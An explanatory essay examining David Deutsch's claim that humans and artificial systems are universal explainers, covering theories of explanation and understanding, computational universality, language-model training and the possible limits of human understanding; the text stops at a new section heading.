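# Can artificial systems be universal explainers, with understanding comparable to human understanding?

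## Explanation, understanding and the idea of a universal explainer

"Universal explainer" is the physicist David Deutsch's term for an entity that can in principle create and understand any explanation that can be understood. Deutsch holds that human beings are universal explainers and that a computer running a suitable program would be one too. He calls such a program an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The idea draws on the philosophy of science and the theory of computation, and it has become practically relevant now that companies train programs to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Some critics doubt that human minds can understand every such explanation, and others doubt that a machine could understand anything.

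### Predicting and explaining

In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) uses conjuring tricks to distinguish prediction from explanation. A spectator who has sat through many shows can predict that the cups will turn out to be empty and that the person sawn in half will walk back on stage unharmed. These predictions are testable and come true every night, but the spectator still has no idea how the tricks work. That ignorance matters when something changes. If the conjurer replaced the balls under the cups with lighted candles, the spectator could not tell from past shows whether the trick was still possible, but someone who knew how it worked could.

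An explanation, in Deutsch's sense, is a statement about what exists, what it does, and how and why. People can apply explanatory knowledge beyond the cases that prompted it. A spectator who predicts that a conjuror's saw will leave a person unharmed has a rule of thumb. Even that rests on some explanation, because a spectator who didn't know this was a conjuring show would conclude that saws are harmless to people. Deutsch infers that no theory is purely predictive, and that people overlook the explanatory part of a rule of thumb only because it is so familiar.

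AlphaFold 2, an AI system from 2020, has put biology in the spectator's position on a large scale. It has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to trust the system's next prediction. He is more tentative about whether AlphaFold 2 helps people understand protein folding, or understands it itself. On Deutsch's definitions, no number of correct predictions can settle either question alone.

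### Good explanations: the case of the seasons

Not every explanation is a good one. In the Greek myth of the seasons, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, and a marriage contract sealed with a magic seed compels her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold. This is an explanation by Deutsch's definition because it is a claim about what causes winter. It is also testable, because if Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once.

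The Persephone myth is flawed as an explanation because anyone can change its details and still account for the seasons. Norse myth attributes the seasons to a war that the god Freyr alternately wins and loses. Deutsch invents another version in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by blowing cold air into the underworld, which pushes warm air up into our world. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm during their winter, they could have added that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself and it ends up in the south.

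The modern explanation of the seasons leaves no such freedom. The Earth's axis leans at about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to the plane of its orbit, so each hemisphere tips towards the Sun for half the year and receives its rays more directly. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the noon Sun is about 63 degrees high at midsummer and 17 degrees high at midwinter. The heat falling on level ground varies with the sine of that angle, so it is roughly three times as great at noon at midsummer as at midwinter. The same tilt fixes the edges of the tropics and the latitude at which the midnight sun begins. Changing the angle to correct one of these results would spoil the others. The Moon cannot replace the Sun in the explanation, because the Moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. Deutsch calls an explanation of this kind "hard to vary", which is his criterion for a good explanation.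 If explorers had found that winter came to both hemispheres at the same time, defenders of the tilt explanation could not have modified it to fit.

Good explanations also tend to have what Deutsch calls reach, the ability to solve problems beyond those they were created to solve. Astronomers first proposed the tilt of the Earth's axis to account for the changing height of the Sun over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, the tilt also explains the seasons, their opposite timing in the two hemispheres, and their absence in the tropics. Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who knows of no land south of Ethiopia and dislikes these consequences. The astronomer could declare that the tilt theory gives the right dates at home and that the seasons keep the same dates everywhere else. This fits all the evidence he has, but it denies that the tilt causes the seasons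 anywhere, even at home, and leaves him with only a rule of thumb. Reach is therefore part of an explanation's content, not an extra step of extrapolation that the theorist can choose whether to take.

Any explanation can be turned into any other with enough additions and deletions, so Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary only has content once someone specifies which variations count. Nobody had turned the criterion into a measurement when Elton (2020) tried to do so in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*. He distinguishes internal variability, which is how far one can alter a theory while keeping its predictions, from external variability, which is how much one must alter it to fit new data. To do this, he treats both scientific explanations and predictive models as functions that turn observations into predictions,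 which sets aside the distinction Deutsch cares about most. For now, informed people still have to judge how hard an explanation is to vary by trying out variations and checking whether the explanation still works, and this applies equally to explanations produced by machines.

Deutsch's definitions are also easier to accept than his treatment of his opponents. He regards both instrumentalism and inductivism as plain errors. Instrumentalism is the view that science can only predict observations, and inductivism is the view that scientists get theories by generalizing from repeated experience. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* called his handling of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature". Readers can use his distinction between explanation and prediction without agreeing that he has refuted every rival view.

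### What a universal explainer is, and is not

In *The Spark*, the third chapter of the book, Deutsch defines people as "entities that can create explanatory knowledge". The definition doesn't mention biology, so a program could qualify. "Universal" means that such an entity can explain anything that can be explained.

Number systems illustrate this sense of "universal". *Book Review*, a long summary of Deutsch's book, recounts that the ancient Greek system had a largest number it could express, whereas the ten digits in use today can express any number. That makes today's system universal, even though nobody has written out all the numbers. Deutsch thinks that explaining works the same way, and that the ability comes in a jump. The web discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces passages in which he offers as a "guess" that every AI (by which he then meant what he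 now calls AGI) would be a general-purpose explainer. He grants that intermediate levels are conceivable, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them.

Universal explainers can differ in speed and memory. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalize both. Deutsch claims only that people are able to create unlimited new knowledge, not that they will. When Naval raised that prospect in the interview *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), Deutsch replied that people are fallible, may miss a solution that is right in front of them, and may destroy themselves first.

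The claim also does not require universal explainers to have equal knowledge. The podcaster Patel pressed Deutsch on this in another interview titled *David Deutsch*. By Patel's figures, between 21 and 24 percent of American adults fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and cannot do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented a quantum algorithm and, if not, whether the theory fails. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could learn to. He said they are held back by what they have learned so far and what they want, which he compares to software. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some brains work less well than others.

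Prehistory raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Deutsch believes that people made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, although they had the capacity for it, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He may be right, but if a population of universal explainers can achieve so little for so long, then no record of failure is strong evidence against universality. By Deutsch's own standard, a theory that can accommodate any failure should cause unease. The claim therefore needs support from an independent argument about what brains and computers can do.

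### What it takes to understand

A universal explainer is supposed to both produce and understand explanations, and philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Much of the debate starts from cases like this one, which Wei (2026) repeats in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*. A child hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child can now correctly answer "why did the house burn down?" but cannot say how wiring starts a fire.

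Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding why something happened is the same as knowing why it happened. On her view, the child lacks further knowledge about damaged wires and how they heat up, rather than some special faculty. A machine would then need only knowledge to understand, and the dispute would be about whether it knows things or only contains sentences that happen to be true.

Michael Strevens holds the stricter view that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that someone can recite an explanation without grasping it. Printing a flawless paragraph on how the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons is therefore not enough for a machine to meet this condition. The machine would also need something inside it that corresponds to the axis, the orbit and the sunlight, and to the way the seasons depend on them, and reading its output cannot establish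 that it has this.

Another approach is to judge understanding by what a person can do with an explanation, above all whether they can answer "what if" questions. James Woodward built an account of causal explanation around such questions. If the Earth's axis stood upright, there would be no seasons. If it lay flat in the plane of the orbit, the midnight sun would reach the equator. A person who understands why the seasons happen can work out both answers without having met either case. This gives the most usable test for a machine, since an examiner only has to ask questions. But if a system was trained on a large share of all published text, that text may include both the question and its answer, so the examiner has to invent cases that nobody has written about. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) also builds on "what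 if" reasoning, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on what the listener already believes. Deutsch's criterion does not take the listener into account, so an explanation can be hard to vary and still be useless to a six-year-old.

Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. Someone who understands the seasons can work out sunrise times for any latitude from the tilt of the Earth's axis and some geometry, without memorizing an almanac. To understand in this sense, a machine would have to hold a similarly compact representation and be able to use it. The ability to use it matters because a compressed computer file is also compact and complete, but has no understanding.

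Compression can also go wrong by discarding the part that explains. Wei's example is a forest fire with four suspected causes: lightning, arson, an unattended campfire and a power-line fault. "One of those four" is a short answer that covers every possibility, but it doesn't identify the cause. Wei's formal system therefore grades such either-or explanations lower than the specific ones they combine. Deutsch finds a similar fault in myths, which can fit every case because they are not tied to the details of any particular one.

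On any of these views, people can understand a thing more or less well. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round counts as understanding this in a primary school but not in an astrophysics seminar, and an undergraduate who meets the seminar's standard may not meet that of a panel of specialists. The standard rises from one setting to the next, but nobody loses any understanding. Wei builds a logic to express this. At the lowest level, a person knows of some explanation *t* that it explains the fact *p*, written K(*t* : *p*), where K means "knows that". Ordinary understanding requires a second explanation, of why the first one explains anything: K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*)). The child in the house-fire case has the first explanation but lacks the second. Further levels represent more demanding standards, and ideal understanding is the limit at which a person meets all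 of them.

In Wei's logic, "A understands better than B" is always about a particular fact, so whether a machine understands as well as a human has no single answer until we specify the fact and the human. Such degrees of understanding are compatible with Deutsch's all-or-nothing universality, because his claim is about which explanations an entity could ever come to understand, while Wei's levels describe how well someone understands one thing now.

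### Universal computers and language models

Most early calculating machines did one job. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal computer, a machine that could do the job of any other. Given a symbolic description of another machine, it carries out the same steps. Laptops and phones are universal computers except that their memory is finite. A phone can run games made for a discontinued console because a program can imitate the console's circuits one operation at a time. With enough time and memory, any universal computer can run any program that another can. Deutsch counts the brain among these machines. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he adds that the laws of physics allow such a computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain.

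A new laptop is computationally universal but cannot explain anything, because it isn't running a program that creates explanations. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* said that with an endless notebook and endless time, he could follow the rules for calculating a certain astronomically large number, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another commenter objected, correctly, that Deutsch does not confuse computational universality with the ability to explain. Deutsch thinks the hardware is already good enough but the right program is missing.

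Current debate centres on large language models. Engineers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They divide a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then records a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. If the network acquires rules of grammar or facts about the Earth's axis, it does so because that reduced the penalty; nobody types them in.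 The penalty is also the number of bits that an efficient code based on the model's probabilities would need to store the token, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. This is one reason Wilkenfeld's account appeals to people who think that these systems understand something.

Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code runs. Models trained this way have learned to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

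In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that developers cannot reach AGI by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, because a thinking being invents and revises its own objectives as it goes. He says a stream of external rewards would be "poison" to a program that thinks this way. He wrote this in 2019, when language models were far weaker. Predicting the next token does resemble the skill of a spectator at a conjuring show who can predict what will appear on stage without knowing how the trick works. But much of the text that networks learn to predict consists of people explaining things, and a network might predict it better by representing what they explain. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this.

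### Three separate questions

Whether any machine could be a universal explainer depends on physics, on the theory of computation and on whether a mind requires anything that a program lacks. The failures of existing systems cannot prove that no machine could be one, and their successes cannot prove that one could, because there may always be a limit they have not yet reached.

Such a machine might reach every explanation that people can reach, but by unfamiliar means or without any experience of understanding. A person could therefore accept that its range would equal ours without accepting that its understanding would be like ours. Deutsch expects a close likeness. He adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticizing. From this he concludes, in a passage that *Book Review* quotes, that humans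 and AIs "will never be other than equal" in any important sense.

The evidence on whether present systems come near to being universal explainers comes from what particular models do and what researchers find inside them, and it goes out of date quickly. Deutsch firmly holds that an artificial universal explainer is possible, but he just as firmly denied that the systems he had seen came near to being one. In February 2023 he told Naval that AI was improving, if anything, in the opposite direction from AGI.

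## The argument that minds are limited only by physical law

Deutsch's reason for thinking that people and AGIs can understand the same things begins with physics. He gave a compact version of it to Patel, and he has defended its parts separately since the 1980s. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical process.
2. Brains are physical objects that can carry out a universal set of operations, so they are universal computers too.
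3. Universal computers differ only in speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both.
4. Explaining is something a program does, whatever hardware it runs on.
5. Humans, aliens and AGIs can therefore reach the same explanations.

Deutsch also claims that people with the right knowledge could bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow, and that calling part of nature inexplicable amounts to believing in the supernatural. The physics in this argument holds up well. Most of the difficulty is in the inference from what a brain could compute to what a person could understand.

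### What Deutsch proved in 1985

Turing conjectured that his universal machine could compute every "function which would naturally be regarded as computable". He could show that it could carry out the procedures mathematicians already knew, but not that it could carry out every procedure anyone might invent. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, Nielsen (2015) quotes Turing's complaint that all arguments for the conjecture were bound to be "appeals to intuition".

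In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned the Church-Turing conjecture into a claim about physics. Physical objects do the computing, so he took the computable functions to be those that some physical object could compute. His principle is that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect if every possible result has the same probability in the computer as in the original system, so that no experiment could tell their outputs apart. The computer operates by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

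Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. The position of a classical pendulum varies continuously, so the pendulum has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them, and the machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer with a finite processor, an unlimited memory of two-state elements, Turing's ordinary operations and eight further operations that each act on a single element. He showed that programs built from these operations can reproduce, to any desired accuracy, any change that quantum theory allows in a finite set of isolated elements.

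Deutsch relied on the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero, to get from "close" to "perfect". He inferred that nobody can completely isolate a real system from its surroundings, so its behaviour always includes some noise. Noise helps because a noisy behaviour is a weighted average of other behaviours. If the computer can simulate two behaviours, it can simulate any mixture of them by choosing between them at random with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Deutsch showed that every physically realizable behaviour of a system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with finitely many perfectly distinguishable states) is a mixture of behaviours that the computer can produce.

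That result makes quantum theory compatible with the principle but does not prove that nature obeys it. Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists know more about the universe. He did have some evidence for the principle, because the thermodynamics of black holes implies that a region with surface area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, which has room for a human brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸, so the number of states is enormous but finite.

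In 2015 Nielsen reported that nobody had derived the principle from the known laws of physics, even in a weaker form requiring only approximate simulation. Physicists had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate some simple quantum field theories, but they had no theory of quantum gravity and no full analysis of how to simulate general relativity. These gaps matter for evaporating black holes but much less for neurons, unless the brain relies on undiscovered physics. Some people have suggested that it does. Deutsch disagrees in his essay for the Oxford Martin School but gives no argument there.

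An approximate simulation is also enough, because brains are noisy and people think despite the noise. A simulation with errors smaller than a brain's own noise might not reproduce a particular person's next thought, but there is no reason to expect it to think any worse. So the claim that a computer could simulate a brain is well supported, but it is empirical and could turn out false. Deutsch told Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II* that our computers are the limit of what anything in the universe can compute "unless quantum theory is wrong".

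### Whether a brain is a universal computer

The philosopher John Searle has objected that people always compare the brain to the latest technology, which was once steam engines and telegraph systems and is now computers. In an extract in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that a computer, unlike a steam engine, is a universal simulator, so there is reason to expect a computer to do whatever neurons do.

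This answers Searle, but it shows only that computers can simulate brains, and they can simulate trees as well. In Naval's interview, co-host Brett Hall asked why a brain then counts as a computer when a tree does not, and Deutsch answered that a tree isn't a general-purpose computer. The claim that a brain is general-purpose therefore needs separate evidence.

One operation, called NAND, is enough to build all the logic in a computer. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. Using the same value for both inputs reverses that value, which is the operation NOT. Reversing the output of a NAND gives AND. Combinations of NANDs can add, compare and move data, and with enough memory they can run any program. Anyone who can follow the rule for NAND and write down the results can, with enough patience and paper, do what any computer does.

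This evidence concerns a person who follows rules one at a time. It doesn't show that a brain can replace its existing program with any other. We can load new software onto a laptop, but nobody knows how to load a program into a brain, and heredity may fix some of the brain's wiring.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Apes have less memory than humans, but he doubts that this would matter much, since people never use all their knowledge at once. In his view, then, apes already have nearly adequate hardware, yet they explain nothing. If he is right, suitable hardware is not enough to make a universal explainer, and the argument has to rest on the program.

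### Special parts of the brain

Deutsch also has to answer the claim that some thoughts need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees, for instance, has suggested that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Others hold that a machine could never love because love depends on particular brain tissue.

Deutsch answers Patel with a replacement argument. Suppose one part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight, and someone is born without it. In other people, that part sends electrical signals along neurons and changes the concentrations of chemicals in the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. If it were connected in the same places, it would do the same job, and the person could love or do mathematics like anyone else.

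The argument works if the missing part contributes only signals and chemicals, and if a computer can work out what they should be. Ordinary neuroscience supports the first condition, and the 1985 result supports the second. Critics who think that consciousness needs more than the right signals will not accept that the device produces the feeling of love as well as the behaviour. But the replacement argument makes it very hard to maintain that only biological tissue could have the abilities that show in behaviour, including the ability to explain.

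The argument gives less support to the claim that all minds have the same range. The patient could not do what other people can until the operation, which was possible because somebody else had worked out what the missing part does and built a substitute. If aliens have a brain part that humans lack, the argument implies that humans could add one, but not that humans can already think what the aliens think or could design the part without help.

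Patel also looked for differences in range among people, citing adults with very low literacy, some of whom cannot find the expiry date on a driver's licence. Deutsch compared them to Hall, who could learn Mandarin but never will. Deutsch added that some of his own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thinks someone who reasons in terms of pride and fear, without much use for logic, would have to absorb a whole culture before understanding quantum computing, but he sees no obstacle in the brain.

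The Mandarin comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have good evidence that Hall could learn Mandarin, but nobody has similar evidence that nearly every adult could learn to explain quantum computing. Hall has already learned one language, and hundreds of millions of ordinary people speak Mandarin. Deutsch said that if 24 percent of a population can't read a licence, the cause is "definitely not hardware", but he gave no reason why a hardware difference couldn't be that common.

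Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait, perhaps an aspect of appearance, might lead adults to treat both twins alike. Patel replied that this trait would have to influence adoptive parents reliably without any researcher noticing it. Patel's argument was stronger, because an unnamed trait could account for any correlation, which makes Deutsch's explanation easy to vary.

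Deutsch doesn't need to win this dispute, though. He also said that a mind's software can be partly genetic, meaning that it is there at the start and can still change. The twin correlation measures how people differ after the upbringings they had, so it doesn't establish a limit on what they could learn after a different one. Patel's evidence counts against the idea that only wishes and culture separate people, but it doesn't show whether people differ in what they can learn or only in how easily they learn it.

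### The jump to universality

If even apes have adequate hardware, the ability to explain must come from a program. Deutsch's essay for the Oxford Martin School argues that since humans can explain and chimpanzees can't, the information that makes the difference must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He therefore thinks it plausible that we need only one more idea to build AGI. That may be too optimistic, because those differences act on a great deal that the two species share. Changing one line of a long program can transform what the program does, but someone who had only that line could not rebuild the rest.

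Deutsch argues that an explaining program should be able to explain everything because of what he calls the jump to universality, in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes universal in some domain. Number systems are his main example. If the largest symbol in a system is M, for a thousand, writing a million takes a thousand Ms, which is little better than tally marks. Adding a symbol for ten thousand helps, but the same problem returns for larger numbers.

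The digits 0 to 9 avoid this because the value of a digit depends on its place. The digits *d*ₙ…*d*₁*d*₀ stand for *d*ₙ × 10ⁿ + … + *d*₁ × 10 + *d*₀, so longer strings can always represent larger numbers without new symbols. The change from pictures to alphabets was a similar jump. A scribe who uses a picture for each word needs a new picture for each new word, whereas a few dozen letters can spell words that nobody has coined yet.

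These cases show that a small change in the rules can remove a limit completely, but establishing this takes a defined domain and a proof that the rules cover it. The place-value rule provably covers all the whole numbers. It doesn't cover everything that people call a number, because no finite string of digits exactly equals one third or the square root of two. For explanations, nobody has defined the domain or proved that any method of thinking covers it. The human ability to explain might cover every possible explanation, or only a large class that looks complete to us.

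Patel supported the point with the example of a cat that opens a door by leaping at the handle from a countertop. The cat has never seen another cat do this, so it seems to have made a guess and tested it. Patel argued that if creativity can exist in such a bounded form, human creativity might be bounded too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes give it a very sophisticated program, which also lets it cope with branches and undergrowth it has never encountered. He added that any cat with the same program would do the same in the same circumstances, and that no cat can tell a story.

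Deutsch may be right about cats, but an inherited program flexible enough to deal with door handles could account for almost any clever thing an animal does. He didn't say what an animal would have to do to show bounded creativity. He has called the view that there are no intermediate levels a guess, and it is still a guess. The argument depends on it, because a mind at an intermediate level could create many explanations and still be unable to create others.

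### Running a program and understanding it

Even if every mind could run every program, running a program is different from understanding what it computes. Suppose aliens send us a program that simulates the brain of one of their physicists, who knows a theory no human has thought of. A clerk executes the program by hand, following one rule at a time and changing symbols in an enormous notebook. Eventually the notebook contains the physicist's answers to any question about the theory.

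The clerk still does not understand the theory. To work out what would happen if one of its assumptions were false, she has to run the program again. She cannot connect the theory with anything else she knows, and she may not realize that the symbols are about physics. If anyone here understands the theory, it is the simulated physicist. Searle's Chinese room argument starts from a similar scene and concludes that no program understands anything. The conclusion here is only that the clerk does not understand the theory, which is true even if the simulated physicist understands it perfectly.

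Deutsch's own philosophy supports this. Deutsch (2016) argues against purely predictive theories and adds in a footnote that a testable theory must at least explain which factors could spoil the test. The clerk has something close to an oracle that returns correct answers, but she does not know which questions are worth asking. The extracts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* also include his rule of thumb that "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." This rule makes the ability to write a program a condition of understanding, and the clerk only executes a program that someone else wrote.

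Researchers who study neural networks are in much the same position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these researchers can read every number inside a network, repeat any run exactly and alter any part at will. They can do everything the clerk can do, at high speed, and still typically do not know how the network performs its task. They could in principle convert the network into a huge tree of "if" statements, but the result would be, as *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts it, "human-readable not human-understandable".

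The same work defines a decision as incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. This standard for understanding is too strict, since people understand why a gas expands when heated without following each molecule. Understanding depends on finding the right level of description. Universality guarantees only that some program gives the same outputs as a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this kind of explanation from one that also matches the network's internal steps, and they want researchers to find the second kind.

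Deutsch could reply that the clerk should have the physicist's program in her brain, as part of her own thinking, rather than execute it by hand. But he told Patel that transferring a human mind into an ape would be immoral because it would "create a person inside deficient brain hardware". This suggests that a new person using the ape's brain would come to understand quantum theory, but the ape would not. In the same way, copying the physicist's entire program into the clerk's brain would produce an alien in a human body. To understand the theory herself, the clerk would have to develop that understanding from her own ideas.

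If a computer can simulate a human brain, and if explaining is something a program does, then a machine could explain whatever a human could. This part of Deutsch's argument holds even if human understanding is limited, because the machine would have the same limits as well as the same abilities. His further claim that human brains can think anything that AGIs can does not follow from universality, because a person could emulate a machine step by step without understanding what it understands.

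### Whether a mind can find the program

A person could close that gap by learning, and Deutsch thinks people can always do so. Universality guarantees only that a suitable program exists, which is a very weak guarantee because the program still has to be found. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, or more than 10³⁰⁰, and a thousand bits is too few to store this paragraph. The set of all possible texts includes a clear account of every theory that anyone will ever understand, but it also includes far more nonsense and many persuasive false accounts.

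A machine could print all possible texts in order of length, and with unlimited time it would print every explanation that a finite text can express. It would not be an explainer, because it couldn't tell which explanations were good. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to cover exhaustively. If people search it by guessing and criticizing, each new idea has to grow out of ideas they already have and survive their objections. People are universal explainers only if this process can lead them from their current ideas to every good explanation and they can recognize each one when they reach it, and Deutsch has no proof of either condition.

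In his account of prehistory, a mind's own program can limit what it can understand, since he thinks early cultures left people "psychologically unable to deviate" from tradition. People did eventually escape, which is a reason to hope that they can escape other mental traps, but it doesn't show that they can escape all of them.

A teacher would make the search far easier. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* describes how students learn a scientific theory. They guess at what it means, use books and teachers to criticize their guesses, and end up with the same theory as the person who created it, because that theory is so hard to vary. An alien or an AGI could help people do this by answering questions and correcting mistakes. People might then understand theories they would never have found by themselves. Teaching is a better argument for shared understanding than emulation is,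 because the students can then use the theory themselves. But it still assumes that they can form each of the guesses they need.

Critics cannot prove the opposite either. Deutsch maintains that nobody could examine an AGI's initial state and prove what it will never think without running it. If the same holds for people, then examining a human brain cannot show which thoughts a person will never have. His claim that people can find any explanation therefore remains a conjecture, though the past growth of knowledge counts in its favour.

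### Forbidden by physics or achievable

Deutsch uses his claims about the world to argue that only physical law could limit what minds can achieve. He holds that every physical transformation, under any given conditions of time and resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example of a simple nuclear-fusion reactor. Nobody could build one when Deutsch wrote the book, but physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so people lacked the knowledge to do it.

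*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that this claim is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The essay replies that the claim has content because it denies that there is any barrier to knowledge besides the laws of physics. In *The Spark*, Deutsch argues for this by supposing that such a barrier existed. If no amount of knowledge could bring about a certain change, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation for this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change after all.

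This is a good argument about transformations, but it leaves open who can obtain the knowledge. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) allows that the human brain, as well as the laws of nature, may impose limits, because nobody can carry out an experiment that nobody can think of. It also points out that if a society must solve a problem to survive and takes too long, it will never solve it. Deutsch accepts that people may fail. But if they always fail at a task because the idea they need never occurs to them, it doesn't help them that the task is "achievable given the right knowledge".

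Deutsch's dichotomy can also apply to learning, since learning changes a brain. Presumably no law of physics forbids turning a brain that doesn't understand a theory into one that does. If so, the dichotomy implies that the change is achievable given knowledge of how to teach the theory to that brain. Someone still has to create that knowledge, so the argument still depends on what people can find out.

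Deutsch argues in *The Spark* that to claim some other intelligence could understand things people never could, even with all the speed and memory they wanted, is to claim that the world isn't explicable. He regards that as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the myth of Persephone. The inference fails as it stands, because a theory that aliens understand and humans can't would still be a natural theory, and the world would be explicable to the aliens. Apes cannot understand quantum mechanics, and nobody concludes that it is supernatural. Deutsch would answer that apes aren't explainers at all, but that works only if anyone who can explain something can explain everything.

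Deutsch made a better argument in his interview with Patel, who asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his view is philosophical. But he objected that particular claims of insolubility are bad explanations because people could make them about anything. Deutsch might as well suspect that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting a prepared script. People who claim that something is impossible should explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove that a problem is undecidable. This is a sound rule for research, because past failures to explain consciousness, for example, are not by themselves a reason to stop trying.

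Deutsch (2004) proposed in *Deutsch's Law* that "every problem that is interesting is also soluble", with the corollary that inherently insoluble problems are inherently boring. Unless we can tell that a problem is boring before we know whether it is soluble, any insoluble problem can be dismissed as boring, and none could count against the law. Deutsch adds that the difference between interesting and boring is objective in the long run, but he gives no test for it. The law is useful as a working attitude, but it is too easy to vary to serve as a premise in a proof that human understanding has no limits.

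### Ideas that nobody would miss

The hardest objection to answer is that people could not notice a thought they were unable to have. Every explanation people have understood is, trivially, one they could understand, so a long list of successes would look the same whether human thought could reach everything or only part of it. Similarly, a person who cannot hear sounds above a certain pitch does not experience a gap where the higher notes should be.

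However, people can detect a missing explanation through the problems it leaves, much as they use instruments to detect sounds too high to hear. In Naval's interview, Deutsch agrees with Hall that a problem, in Popper's sense, is a clash between ideas, and they discuss Mercury's orbit. By 1859 astronomers knew that the orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and some of them looked for an unseen planet. Nobody then had the idea of curved spacetime, which Einstein used to explain the discrepancy in 1915, but astronomers could still measure the discrepancy for more than fifty years before that. If an idea beyond human reach made a difference to anything people observe, they could detect that it was missing in the same way.

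People could not tell from the trace whether the explanation was out of reach or merely hard to find. In 1900, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit would have looked the same in either case. An unreachable idea that made no difference to anything people observe or think about would leave no trace at all. So the objection doesn't show that there are unreachable ideas, but it does weaken the record of past successes as evidence that there are none.

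Neural networks may provide better evidence than introspection, because they sometimes solve problems using concepts that are not obvious to people, and researchers can examine those concepts from outside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Deutsch to propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they succeed on new cases. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that their field cannot succeed unless it is true. Each time researchers work out such an algorithm, the conjecture gains some support. If they failed for decades to understand one, they would know that it worked, but would be as unsure as the astronomers of 1900 whether they could ever understand it.

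## Limits set by time, memory and computability

Deutsch's five-step argument assumes that minds have as much time and memory as they need, and he recognizes how much this assumes. When he told Patel that a brain can run any program, he immediately added that he didn't "really mean any". Two people who will be dead in a hundred years can have only a limited number of conversations, and some route-planning problems would take them longer than the age of the universe to solve. Better hardware would ease these limits, but only as far as physics allows, and some problems can't be solved at any speed.

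### What a kilogram of matter could compute

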